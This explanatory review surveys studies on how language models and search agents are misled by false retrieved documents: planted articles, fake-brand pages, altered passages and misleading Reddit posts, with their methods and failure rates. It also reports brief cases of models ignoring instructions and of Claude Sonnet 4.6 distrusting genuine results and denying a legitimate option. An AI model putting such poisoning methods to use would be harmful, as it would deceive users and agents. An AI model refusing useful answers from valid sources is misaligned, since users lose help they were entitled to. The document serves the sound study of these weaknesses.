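A search usually returns several documents, so a false one may appear alongside true ones. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) varied the mix of true and false passages using 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. Each model answered first with no documents and then with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false ones. The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted.

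Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. The table shows how many of those correct answers each model then lost, calculated from the published percentages. Llama's percentages fit a total of 48 questions but not the stated 49, so the analysis probably left out one question.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o, of 74 | Llama-3.1-8B, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
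| None | 28 (37.8%) | 20 (41.7%) |
| One | 31 (41.9%) | 23 (47.9%) |
| Two | 34 (45.9%) | 28 (58.3%) |
| Three | 42 (56.8%) | 27 (56.3%) |

Taken alone, the 56.8% figure greatly overstates the effect of falsehood, because GPT-4o also lost 37.8% of its right answers when given three Wikipedia passages. Only the difference of 19 points, or 14 questions, is evidence of an effect from the false content. Yigit-Sert suggests that the Wikipedia passages, which a program selected, were sometimes noisy or incomplete. With so few questions, the smaller differences mean little. GPT-4o lost only three more answers with one false passage than with none, and Llama's improvement from two false passages to three was a single question.

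GPT-4o also seems to have made different kinds of errors with true and false passages. Yigit-Sert judged all the answers by hand and rated the wording of each wrong one as 0 if it hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. GPT-4o's average was 1.607 points higher with three false passages than with none. Because the maximum is 2, the average with true passages was at most 0.393, so at least 17 of those 28 wrong answers were hedged. The average with false passages was at least 1.607, so at most 8 of those 42 were hedged. GPT-4o apparently hesitated when it erred with true passages, whereas false passages led it to state errors firmly. If so, the falsehoods may have misled it on more questions than the 14 extra ones it got wrong, but this depends on one researcher's ratings.

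Fasolino found a much steeper rise with the compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, which also received three passages per question. Fasolino altered the passages using simple rules that swapped a name, changed a number or inserted a negation. The "fooled" rate covers only the runs in which the model answered correctly with the original passages, and is the share of those in which it no longer did so with the altered ones. The other percentages in the table are shares of all runs.

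| Passages altered | Runs | Fooled | Repeated a planted detail | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| One | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| Two | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| Three | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The fooled rate includes abstentions, which make up much of it. With all three passages altered, the model abstained about four times as often as it repeated something false. More than half of the answers that repeated a planted detail also said that the evidence was insufficient, so an abstention doesn't show that the model had rejected the falsehood.

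The top row comes from the rerun that corrected the baseline. The original program had calculated the number of passages to alter, m, from a requested proportion p:

m = max(1, ⌊3p⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down, and the 1 sets a minimum, so a request to alter 0% of the passages still altered one. The runs meant to be clean included an answer that placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". After the rerun, Fasolino withdrew several claims, including a ranking of the three editing rules.

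The rest of the curve is less certain than it looks. The experiment had only 37 distinct questions, and the rows cover different mixtures of them because each rule only works on passages that contain something it can change. For three altered passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

One false passage in three did far more damage here than in the test of GPT-4o, possibly because the model was weaker. Another possible reason is that Fasolino wrote ten detailed passages to cover the questions, so in many cases perhaps only one of the three retrieved passages contained the answer. If that passage was the one edited, nothing else in the prompt would contradict it. The instructions were also very different.

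### Obedience and belief

Fasolino told the model to answer only from the context, and to reply "Not enough information" if the context wasn't sufficient. With three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. Yet with no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.6% when it had the unaltered retrieved passages. For example, it named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team when it had no passages, but abstained when retrieval supplied the wrong ones.

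The model was doing what the instruction required. If it then repeats a passage's claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, it may again be following the instruction without accepting the claim. The experiment shows how a system behaves when it must use its documents, which is a common and practical design. But it can't show whether a false document would change the model's answer to a request for the truth. Testing that requires an instruction that lets the model use its memory. When RAG-Stress allowed this, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 was misled fell from 15.9% to 5.9%, so most of that model's apparent susceptibility came from the instruction to defer to the documents.

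But obedience can't explain everything. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) told six models to combine the supplied text with their own knowledge. When the text was irrelevant, many of the models still chose "unknown", even though the researchers had already checked that the models knew the relevant facts. The researchers then tried two stronger instructions, one to rely on the model's own knowledge and another to write that knowledge down before answering. The table shows how often four of the models chose "unknown" on one set of factual questions.

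| Model | Combine both | Rely on own knowledge | Write it down first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2-7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

GPT-4o failed to use its memory half the time, even though it was allowed to. Cheng and colleagues speculate that this failure comes from training on examples that can be answered from either a supplied text or memory, but rarely require both. o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, did much better, which suggests that the failure isn't inevitable.

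Conflicting texts were harder to resist. When told to combine both sources, few models other than o1-preview had a memorisation ratio above 10%. Telling the models to trust their own knowledge in a conflict almost doubled the ratios. Making them write down that knowledge first raised the ratios further, though seldom above 60% on scientific and factual questions. The models did better with common sense and with popular subjects. They were worst at resisting an invented extra property of something they knew, perhaps because nothing they had memorised directly contradicted it.

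These instructions are for an experiment in which the researchers know the text is false. In a real system, telling a model to trust its memory whenever a source contradicts it would also make the model reject a page that correctly named PayPal's new chief executive.

### One conflict, five tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the facts the same. They chose questions to which real sources give different answers, and asked each model in several wordings whether each answer was right. If a model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other, they treated the accepted answer as its belief.

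Each model then read a passage that either agreed with its belief or contradicted it. Some contradictions were real passages supporting the other answer, which the researchers call highly plausible. For contradictions of low plausibility, GPT-4o rewrote a passage to conflict with common knowledge or logic. For example, if a model believed that boulders from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a highly plausible contradiction would say that the gravity of Mars caused them, and one of low plausibility would say that a dance party did.

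The five tasks were:

- **Copying:** extract the sentence in the passage that answers the question.
- **Context only:** answer from the passage and ignore any other knowledge.
- **Memory only:** ignore the passage and answer from memory.
- **Memory and context:** report both the remembered answer and the passage's answer.
- **Two passages:** read one passage on each side and report both answers.

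Conflict made little difference to copying but did much more harm on the other tasks, including for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from December 2025. On the memory-only task, where GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage, it was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. On the context-only task, where it was told to follow the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one. GPT-5.2 often broke both instructions, so evidently not all models follow a context-only instruction perfectly, as Fasolino's small model did.

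The researchers also added an explanation to the plausible contradictions of why the other answer was right. The table gives accuracy for two of the smaller models.

| Task | Model | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4% | 70.2% | 85.5% | 41.6% |
| | Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 42.2% | 38.2% |
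| Memory only | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 48.4% |
| | Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 6.4% | 51.4% |

The explanation made Qwen more likely to follow the passage on both tasks. This raised its accuracy by 15 points when it was supposed to answer only from the passage, and lowered it by 22 points when it was supposed to use its memory. Anything else that increases reliance on context has the same drawback. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the explained version also improved accuracy on the context-only task, and lowered accuracy on the memory task less than the explanation did.

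The models did poorly when they had to report both sides. On the two-passage task, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 59.7 with a plausible contradiction and 66.6 with an implausible one. F1 combines the share of the model's chosen answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it chose. A model that always chose just one of the two correct answers would score about 67, so GPT-5.2's results don't show that it usually reported the disagreement. Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.2 with plausible contradictions, but chose exactly the two correct answers only 1.3% of the time.

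The fall from 89.2% to 33.7% is large, but some of the changed answers may have been closer to the truth, so it doesn't measure how often the model was misled. The plausible passages were real sources and may have been right, and "correct" on the memory-only task means only that the model repeated its earlier answer. The implausible passages are closer to planted falsehoods. With those, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, so it abandoned at least 19% of the answers it gave with an agreeing passage, even though it had been told to ignore the text.

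One check casts doubt on part of the pattern. Sun and colleagues gave Mistral-7B weaker and stronger versions of the instructions and report that the order of the results stayed the same. Their figures support this for the memory-only task. On the context-only task, however, accuracy was 44% to 46% with agreeing passages and 54% to 58% with plausible contradictions, the reverse of the order in the table above.

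They also found that a conflict can affect a model that marks other models' answers. In one case, a passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and a model faithfully reported it. GPT-4o, as the judge, marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous, despite instructions not to check facts. On 50 answers, its agreement with human markers was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Studies that use a model to measure faithfulness may therefore miss some faithful answers when the document is false.

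### Benchmarks that reward following a falsehood

Many benchmarks always treat the context as correct, so they don't test whether a model can judge which source to trust. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) uses Longpre's method to build a test called NQ-SUB, which replaces the correct name in a passage with a random one and counts the random name as the right answer. FaithEval scores its marshmallow-moon problems the same way. By this standard, Llama2 would have scored about 87% on RECALL's edited EventKG passages instead of 13%.

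Such tests suit the lawyer who wants a contract's terms, but they are risky as a general target for developers. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on altered passages, it almost stopped repeating memorised answers, and its scores on unfamiliar questions rose by 4% to 7%. But the same training presumably made the model easier to mislead with a planted falsehood, since it taught the model to answer "Taiwan" when the altered passage said so.

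## Search agents that meet a false page

In the tests so far, researchers chose what the model read. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to answer. It can check a doubtful claim against a second source, which is one of the ways out of the two-worlds argument. But it can also stop at the first apparent answer without reading a second source.

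Agents often stop searching early even when nobody has planted a false page. *DoGBench* (2026) cites the SeekBench benchmark, where agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. The shopping agents in *CAVEAT* (2026) often failed by choosing an acceptable product after comparing only a few visible options. In one test, agents looked at a particular product in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. When the researchers made that product more prominent, agents bought it in 48 of 60 runs. *FALCA* (2026) added a step that looks for evidence against the agent's current answer, which modestly raised a small model's average score on five ordinary search benchmarks, from 51.8 to 55.5.

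### One false article in an invented world

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested agents on subjects that no model could know about. They had GPT-5 generate four fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, 43% of them unreliable by design. They then asked GPT-5 each question four times without tools and dropped those it answered correctly at least twice, which left 587 questions.

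The agent has two tools. One returns ten search results, each with a title, a snippet and a site name, and the other opens an article. The agent can use them for up to 100 rounds. In the adversarial condition, a false article written for the question appears at the top of the first set of results, but the true articles remain available. Six OpenAI models attempted every question ten times in each condition.

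One question is about the maximum penalty per violation under a fictional law, the Agent Accountability Act. Four articles on different sites give $2.5 million, while the false article gives $8.7 million. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence, although true articles were second and third on the same results page. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million. If all five sources were independent and each was right 70% of the time, the odds in favour of $2.5 million would be about 13 to 1 by Bayes' rule.

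The last column of the table divides each model's fall in accuracy by its accuracy with ordinary search.

| Model | Ordinary search | False article ranked first | Net share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The false article hardly changed how much the models searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without it and 6.61 with it, both far below the limit. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. More searching wouldn't always have helped. GPT-5 once made 162 calls while building a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

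These questions lie beyond the models' knowledge boundary, so RECALL's M-Rate would be meaningless here, and the models can only compare sources. A real user's agent is in the same position when asked about last week's news or an obscure company. The two-worlds argument doesn't excuse the failures, because if the penalty really had been $8.7 million, the other articles would have given that figure too.

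Shah and Ozgur also tested people to check that the questions were answerable. Using the same search tool, people scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The sample was only 50 questions from one world, and 93% of 50 isn't a whole number, so the paper must leave out some detail of the scoring. People also seem to have seen the same questions in both conditions, with other questions in between, so some may have remembered an answer from the honest version. These problems could have raised the 93% a little, but they are unlikely to explain the 75-point gap between people and GPT-5.

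The near-zero scores of o4-mini and o1-mini with ordinary search are surprising, because people found the questions easy, and the paper doesn't explain the scores. It also describes its prompt as measuring "base" behaviour without special advice about sources, but the prompt includes instructions to be sceptical and to compare several sources. That advice, at least in this general form, wasn't enough to stop the models from being misled. The false article was always the top result, so the experiment can't show whether the models trusted it because of its rank or would also have followed it from eighth place.

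### A false summary against true records

In *DRNOISE* (2026), the false page states an answer directly, while the agent has to work out the true answer from several records. The benchmark has 100 tasks of ten types, such as choosing a supplier, ranking candidates or adding up costs. People wrote and checked the tasks.

One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer directly. The agent can start from a vendor directory, in which code V-73 is Brindle Components and V-18 is Orison Fabrication. Other records show when each certificate expires, which shipments belong to which supplier, and when each shipment was due and arrived. Together, these records show that only Brindle met both conditions. A separate chain of records, based on payment accounts and gate logs, leads to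 the same answer. The noisy version of the task adds a short trade-press review that falsely names Orison as the supplier that met both.

The agent may search up to 100 times, and each search returns excerpts from five documents. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often a model switched to the planted answer on tasks it solved without the false summary. This measure is similar to the share misled, but its baseline is accuracy with honest search instead of closed-book accuracy.

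| Model | Without the false summary | With it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B's score fell by only 7 points because it was already low. A single false document among many true ones lowered the other four models' scores by 66 to 88 points. GPT-5.4 also fell from 70% to 22% when it ran in a different agent program, MiroFlow, so the result doesn't depend on one piece of software. The type of source mattered somewhat. GPT-5.4 solved 35 of the 100 tasks when the false claim came from an anonymous forum post, and 12 when the same claim came from the trade review. An official-looking audit report didn't lower the score any more than the trade review did.

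### Not finding the refutation, or not using it

An agent may stop searching before it reads anything that contradicts the false summary, or it may read the contradiction and follow the summary anyway. The researchers examined three of GPT-5.4's failures closely and found examples of both. In a task about the code name of an experiment, the agent stopped after two searches and chose the planted name, "Silver Larch". The records it had found were also compatible with the correct name, "Blue Heron", so its choice was reasonable on that evidence, but it should have kept searching. In another supplier task, the agent answered Rook Machining, although the records showed that a Rook shipment due at 11:30 arrived at 12:06 and that Palisade Coatings met every condition. The agent had retrieved the record of the late delivery twice and made nine searches, four more than it had needed without the false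 summary.

Overall, GPT-5.4 often seems to have stopped searching early. With the false summary present, it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 of 100 runs instead of 45. On 68 tasks, it gave the right answer without the summary and the planted answer with it. It had retrieved a complete chain in only 10 of those.

The researchers then removed the need to search by putting all the records in the prompt. GPT-5.4 solved all 100 tasks this way, and 91 when the prompt also included the false summary. At least 59 of the 68 lost tasks must be among those 91 (68 + 91 − 100 = 59). So the model could nearly always work out the right answer when it was given the evidence.

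Besides stopping early, GPT-5.4 used evidence badly. At least 10 of the 16 runs that retrieved a complete chain despite the false summary ended in the planted answer. That is 63% or more, compared with 8% when all the records were in the prompt. Sixteen runs are too few for a precise estimate, but evidence appears to be much harder to use when it arrives in pieces over several searches than when it is all presented together.

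*DRNOISE* combines the two failures in one equation. Let r be the chance that the agent obtains a refutation before it stops. Let δ₀ be the chance that it gives the planted answer without a refutation, and δ₁ the chance that it does so with one. Then

chance of the planted answer = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Suppose an agent finds a refutation 40% of the time. It follows the summary in 10% of those cases and in all of the others, so it gives the planted answer in 0.04 + 0.6 = 64% of cases. This rate would fall only to 60% if the agent always rejected the summary after finding a refutation, but to 10% if it always found one.

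The paper also proves a bound on r. Suppose that a refutation takes several steps to assemble, that the agent's chance of stopping before each search is at most some limit, and that each search has at least some minimum chance of completing a step. The guaranteed chance of success then shrinks with each added step, because the agent must complete them all before it stops. With three steps, a 10% chance of stopping before each search and a 50% chance that a search completes a step, the guarantee is about 55%, even with an unlimited number of searches. A larger search budget doesn't help an agent that stops early. GPT-5.4 used fewer than five of its 100 permitted searches on average, so its budget clearly wasn't the problem.

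The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so some agents that fit the assumptions may do better. The researchers didn't measure the stopping or progress rates of any real model, so the theorem explains how early stopping could cause these failures but doesn't show that it did.

### Telling the agent to check

GPT-5.4's score with the false summary rose from 12 to 28 out of 100 when it was given a general instruction to check its answer against the documents and keep searching instead of accepting the first plausible answer. (The 12 is from a single run, while the 15.7% in the table is an average of three.) It solved 67 with a more specific instruction, which warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly and told it to follow the underlying records if they disagreed with a summary. With a stricter version that required at least two supporting records, it solved 64.

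The jump from 28 to 67 shows that GPT-5.4 could solve most of these tasks but didn't by default. It is weaker evidence of how to protect a real agent, because the instruction describes the trap the researchers had set. In these tasks the records are always true and the conflicting summary is always false. In real use, a clerk can mistype a date in a ledger and a later report can correct it, and an agent with the same instruction would then side with the ledger. The researchers therefore treat the specific prompts as a way to diagnose the failure, not as a proposed defence.

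Another experiment made the truth easier to find by replacing one chain of records with a report that stated the right answer. GPT-5.4 then solved 63 tasks. Much of the damage therefore came from the false answer being easier to find than the true one. But even with this report available, GPT-5.4 still gave the planted answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved without the false summary.

### Research reports

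False documents can mislead an agent even when longer research gives it more chances to correct a mistake. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two open-source research programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models, on 100 tasks that ask for a full report. They added documents supporting a specific false conclusion to the search results, and counted a report as misled only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own. No reports were misled without the false documents. With one false document, 54.7% were misled, and the share peaked at 61.0% with three.

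Timing made the most difference. The false conclusion appeared in 40.5% of reports when the agent saw the documents before starting its research, 44.2% when it saw them midway and 85.5% when it saw them just before writing. Further research therefore helps agents discard false material, which fits the stopping problem in *DRNOISE*.

The models could recognise these documents as misleading when that was their task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools all judged it misleading, and the five included the three models used in the agents. Like GPT-5.4 with the supplier records, these models could check the documents but often didn't while working on something else.

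The team tried two remedies on DeerFlow: an instruction to verify important claims and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Together they changed the rate from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 15–62%. For one model, the combination was worse than either remedy alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated results as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

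Google's Gemini Deep Research, the only commercial research product in the study, endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The researchers couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files. An agent may reasonably give more weight to files from its user, so these figures are hard to compare with the others.

### Recommendations

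In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents for shopping advice. They planted pages about invented brands among 72,039 real web pages and counted how often an agent that had come across a fake brand then recommended it. The planted pages had three levels, from a bare claim to pages with apparent corroboration. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the fake brand 29.7% of the time at the lowest level and 51.6% at the highest.

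Their study has the most direct test of whether choosing its own searches helps a model. For Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, they compared the full agent with a version that made one search, received the top pages and had to answer immediately. Both models were less likely to recommend a fake brand when they chose their own searches, with or without a prompt that warned about manipulation, and even on questions where both versions had seen the fake brand. Letting the models reason at length before answering also reduced the rate of fake-brand recommendations, by between 9 and 20 percentage points.

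The warning helped some models far more than others:

| Model | Ordinary prompt, by level | Prompt with warning, by level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7%, 38.6%, 51.6% | 17.2%, 19.6%, 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3%, 47.6%, 46.8% | 33.3%, 49.2%, 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5%, 32.3%, 35.9% | 10.9%, 24.2%, 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4%, 63.8%, 65.1% | 54.7%, 51.7%, 46.8% |

Agents checked a fake brand against an independent page in only about 2% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 17% with the warning. In 23 of the runs with the warning, an agent first accepted a fake brand and then found independent evidence, and it dropped the brand in 17 of them. These figures seem to contradict Bi and colleagues' conclusion that checking rarely leads an agent to change its mind. The warning also increased the amount of text the models processed by about 25% and made the advice of all ten slightly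 less useful.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with planted search results that promoted a particular product or service. The share of answers that recommended it ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are averages over six kinds of manipulation, three of which almost never worked. When several planted sources appeared to agree independently, the average across models was 24.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash made the planted recommendation 72.7% of the time.

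Searching more didn't make a model safer in this test. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.90 searches per question and followed the planted results 9.1% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.36 searches and followed them 0.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied on what they already knew, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results.

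A smaller test supports this explanation. The researchers asked for add-on skills for OpenClaw, a new AI assistant that the models presumably knew little about. When the search results promoted an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases with genuine results, and in eight of those it denied that OpenClaw or its skills were a legitimate option. GPT-5.4-mini therefore stopped resisting false results when it probably knew too little about the topic, while Claude avoided the invented skill because it distrusted the results whether or not they were genuine.

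### The same models in different tests

Several of these studies tested some of the same models or closely related ones, and the table shows how often each model followed the false material. The figures from Zhu and colleagues are for three false documents, and those from Bi and colleagues are ranges across levels with the ordinary prompt.

| Developer | *DRNOISE* | Zhu and colleagues | Bi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
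|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash: 98% | V4 Pro: 60% and 65% | V4 Flash: 36–44% | V4 Flash: 20%; V4 Pro: 9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 73% | Gemini Deep Research: 54% | – | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 26% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 80% | – | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33–48% | GPT-5.4-mini: 1% |
| Anthropic | – | – | Claude Opus 4.8: 30–52% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0% |

The rates fall from left to right in every row. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the false material almost always in one study and a fifth of the time in another, so a single rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test. The rates probably differ mainly because of how much the model can contribute from memory. The suppliers in *DRNOISE* are fictional, whereas a model asked for a good tax program can draw on training data that covers several real ones but not the planted one. The studies also count failures differently, which affects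 the rates, especially in the last column, where the averages include manipulations that hardly ever worked.

Two of the studies found that search rank made little difference, which casts some doubt on Shah and Ozgur's suggestion that agents treat the top result as the most reliable. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the false conclusion appeared in 66.2% of reports when the false documents were at the front of the results and 64.5% when they were at the back. Chen and colleagues also found no significant effect of rank in tests on Gemini 3 Flash. Perhaps rank matters more in the Synthetic Web because the agent receives only titles and snippets and has to choose which articles to open, but nobody has tested this.

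The evidence is less consistent on whether more false documents do more harm. Adding more than one made little difference to Zhu and colleagues' open-source agents. For Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues found that when the planted sources looked distinct, the rate rose from 39% with one to 55% with two and 77% with three. It stayed flat when the same source was repeated. The distinct-looking sources also had a single author, so they deserved no more weight than the repeated one, but agents apparently have trouble recognising this. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning also follow paraphrased copies of a false claim.

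### How realistic the tests are

All of these studies guarantee, or make very likely, that the agent meets the false page, so their results are failure rates given exposure and don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer. If one question in a hundred had a false page like those in *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy would fall only from 81.7% to about 81.0%, though anyone who asked a question that a dishonest seller had targeted would still face the much higher failure rate.

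Language models wrote most of the false pages, and in the Synthetic Web they also wrote the true ones. The style there may therefore be more uniform than on the real web, which could make the false article harder to spot. But agents can also fail when the other search results are real. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), the SafeSearch benchmark inserted one unreliable machine-written website into real results for 300 test cases, and the most vulnerable agent set-up failed in 90.5% of them.

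The false pages also fit their questions unusually well. The review of Orison Fabrication repeats both conditions in the question, while the truth is deliberately spread across several records. Few honest mistakes would match a question so closely, and many true answers are stated plainly somewhere, so the 63 tasks that GPT-5.4 solved when a true report was available may be a better guide to ordinary questions than the 12 it solved without one. However, auditing a company or checking a supplier often does involve scattered records and a confident summary, and people want to give this work to agents.

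Some of the damage may come from distraction rather than falsehood. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted only true documents, each answering a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by as much as 17.3. Distraction probably doesn't explain all of the damage, though, because these falls, while serious, are far smaller than most of those reported above, and in *DRNOISE* the models mostly gave the specific answer in the false summary.

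None of the five main studies tested Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon, the current flagship models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) dates their releases to September and October 2026. Newer models have usually done better than older relatives in the same test. GPT-5 lost a smaller share of its right answers than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed planted recommendations less often than Gemini 3 Flash. In the shopping test, Qwen3.8-27B resisted fake brands better at every level than the older Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 15 times its size. The flagships may well continue this trend, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in these studies, still recommended a fake brand in roughly a third to a half of the runs in which they encountered one.

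## Misleading documents found in the wild, and deployed systems

In most of the tests so far, researchers wrote the false pages to fit their questions. Pages that people publish for their own reasons may be slanted, a few months out of date or only loosely related to the question, and accurate pages on the same subject often appear beside them. Several benchmarks use text like this, and journalists and fact-checkers have tested the chatbots that the public uses.

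### Reddit posts about political claims

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues collected their Reddit posts for the RAGuard benchmark. It has 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The researchers left out claims that PolitiFact rated partly true and sorted the rest into true and false, in almost equal numbers. For each claim, GPT-4 suggested keywords for a Google search restricted to Reddit, which supplied up to ten posts.

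The researchers labelled a post misleading if that post alone led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, supporting if it led GPT-4 to the right verdict, and unrelated if GPT-4 considered it irrelevant. Of the 16,331 posts, 16.4% were supporting, 11.1% misleading and 72.5% unrelated. On the supporting and misleading labels, agreement with GPT-4 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.65 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

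Eight models judged the claims with no post, with the one or five posts most similar to the claim, and with only posts labelled misleading. The prompts included a warning that the posts might be unrelated or wrong.

| Model | No post | Most similar post | Five most similar | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
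| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

Ordinary retrieval made every model less accurate, although o4-mini lost less than a point. With misleading posts, accuracy fell by 43.5% on average relative to the score with no post. (The paper gives 46.5%, which matches the average without OLMo-1B.)

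Only 788 claims have a misleading post, while the first column appears to cover all 2,648, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure how often the posts misled a model. The researchers also chose these posts because they had fooled GPT-4, so scores below 50% are much less surprising. A model that always drew the same conclusion from them as GPT-4 would score zero. GPT-4o's 46% therefore suggests that it often read a post differently than GPT-4 did or relied on its own knowledge.

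When the researchers used all the posts linked to each claim, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 14 points, to 53.2%. If GPT-4o read the posts one at a time in the proportions above, the misleading ones would explain only about 2 of those points, so they may not be the main problem. The scoring may explain some of the rest, because it counted any reply other than true or false as wrong, including a reasonable one such as "the post doesn't settle this".

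People seem to handle the posts better than the models do. On 64 of the claims, two people with basic political knowledge did better with the posts than without them, and two experts did about equally well either way. Four people are too few for a precise comparison with the models.

### Search results that disagree

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, used Google to search the web for answers to 1,510 factual questions that each had one definite answer. A paid annotator read up to ten results for each question and noted which answer each result supported. About a quarter of the questions had conflicting results, and these had an average of 2.47 different answers. For example, the results suggested that Kendrick Lamar's first album came out in June 2003, in July 2011 or at the end of the 2010s.

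Models answered fewer questions correctly when the results conflicted. Exact-match accuracy fell from 54.1% to 42.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 53.1% to 35.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 52.0% to 42.5% for Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. These gaps may overstate the effect of conflict, because the two groups contain different questions. Almost 40% of the "how" questions had conflicting results, compared with about 20% of the "who" questions, and "how" questions may be harder even without conflict.

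The annotators most often chose the answer that the largest number of results supported. Telling the models to do the same raised accuracy on conflicting questions by about 2 points for Claude and Phi-3 and lowered it by 2 for GPT-4o-mini. At least half of the results supported a single answer in only 29% of the conflicts. In a defence that counts votes, such as RobustRAG, the leading answer may therefore have only a small margin on real search results, even without an attack.

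### Pages that used to be true

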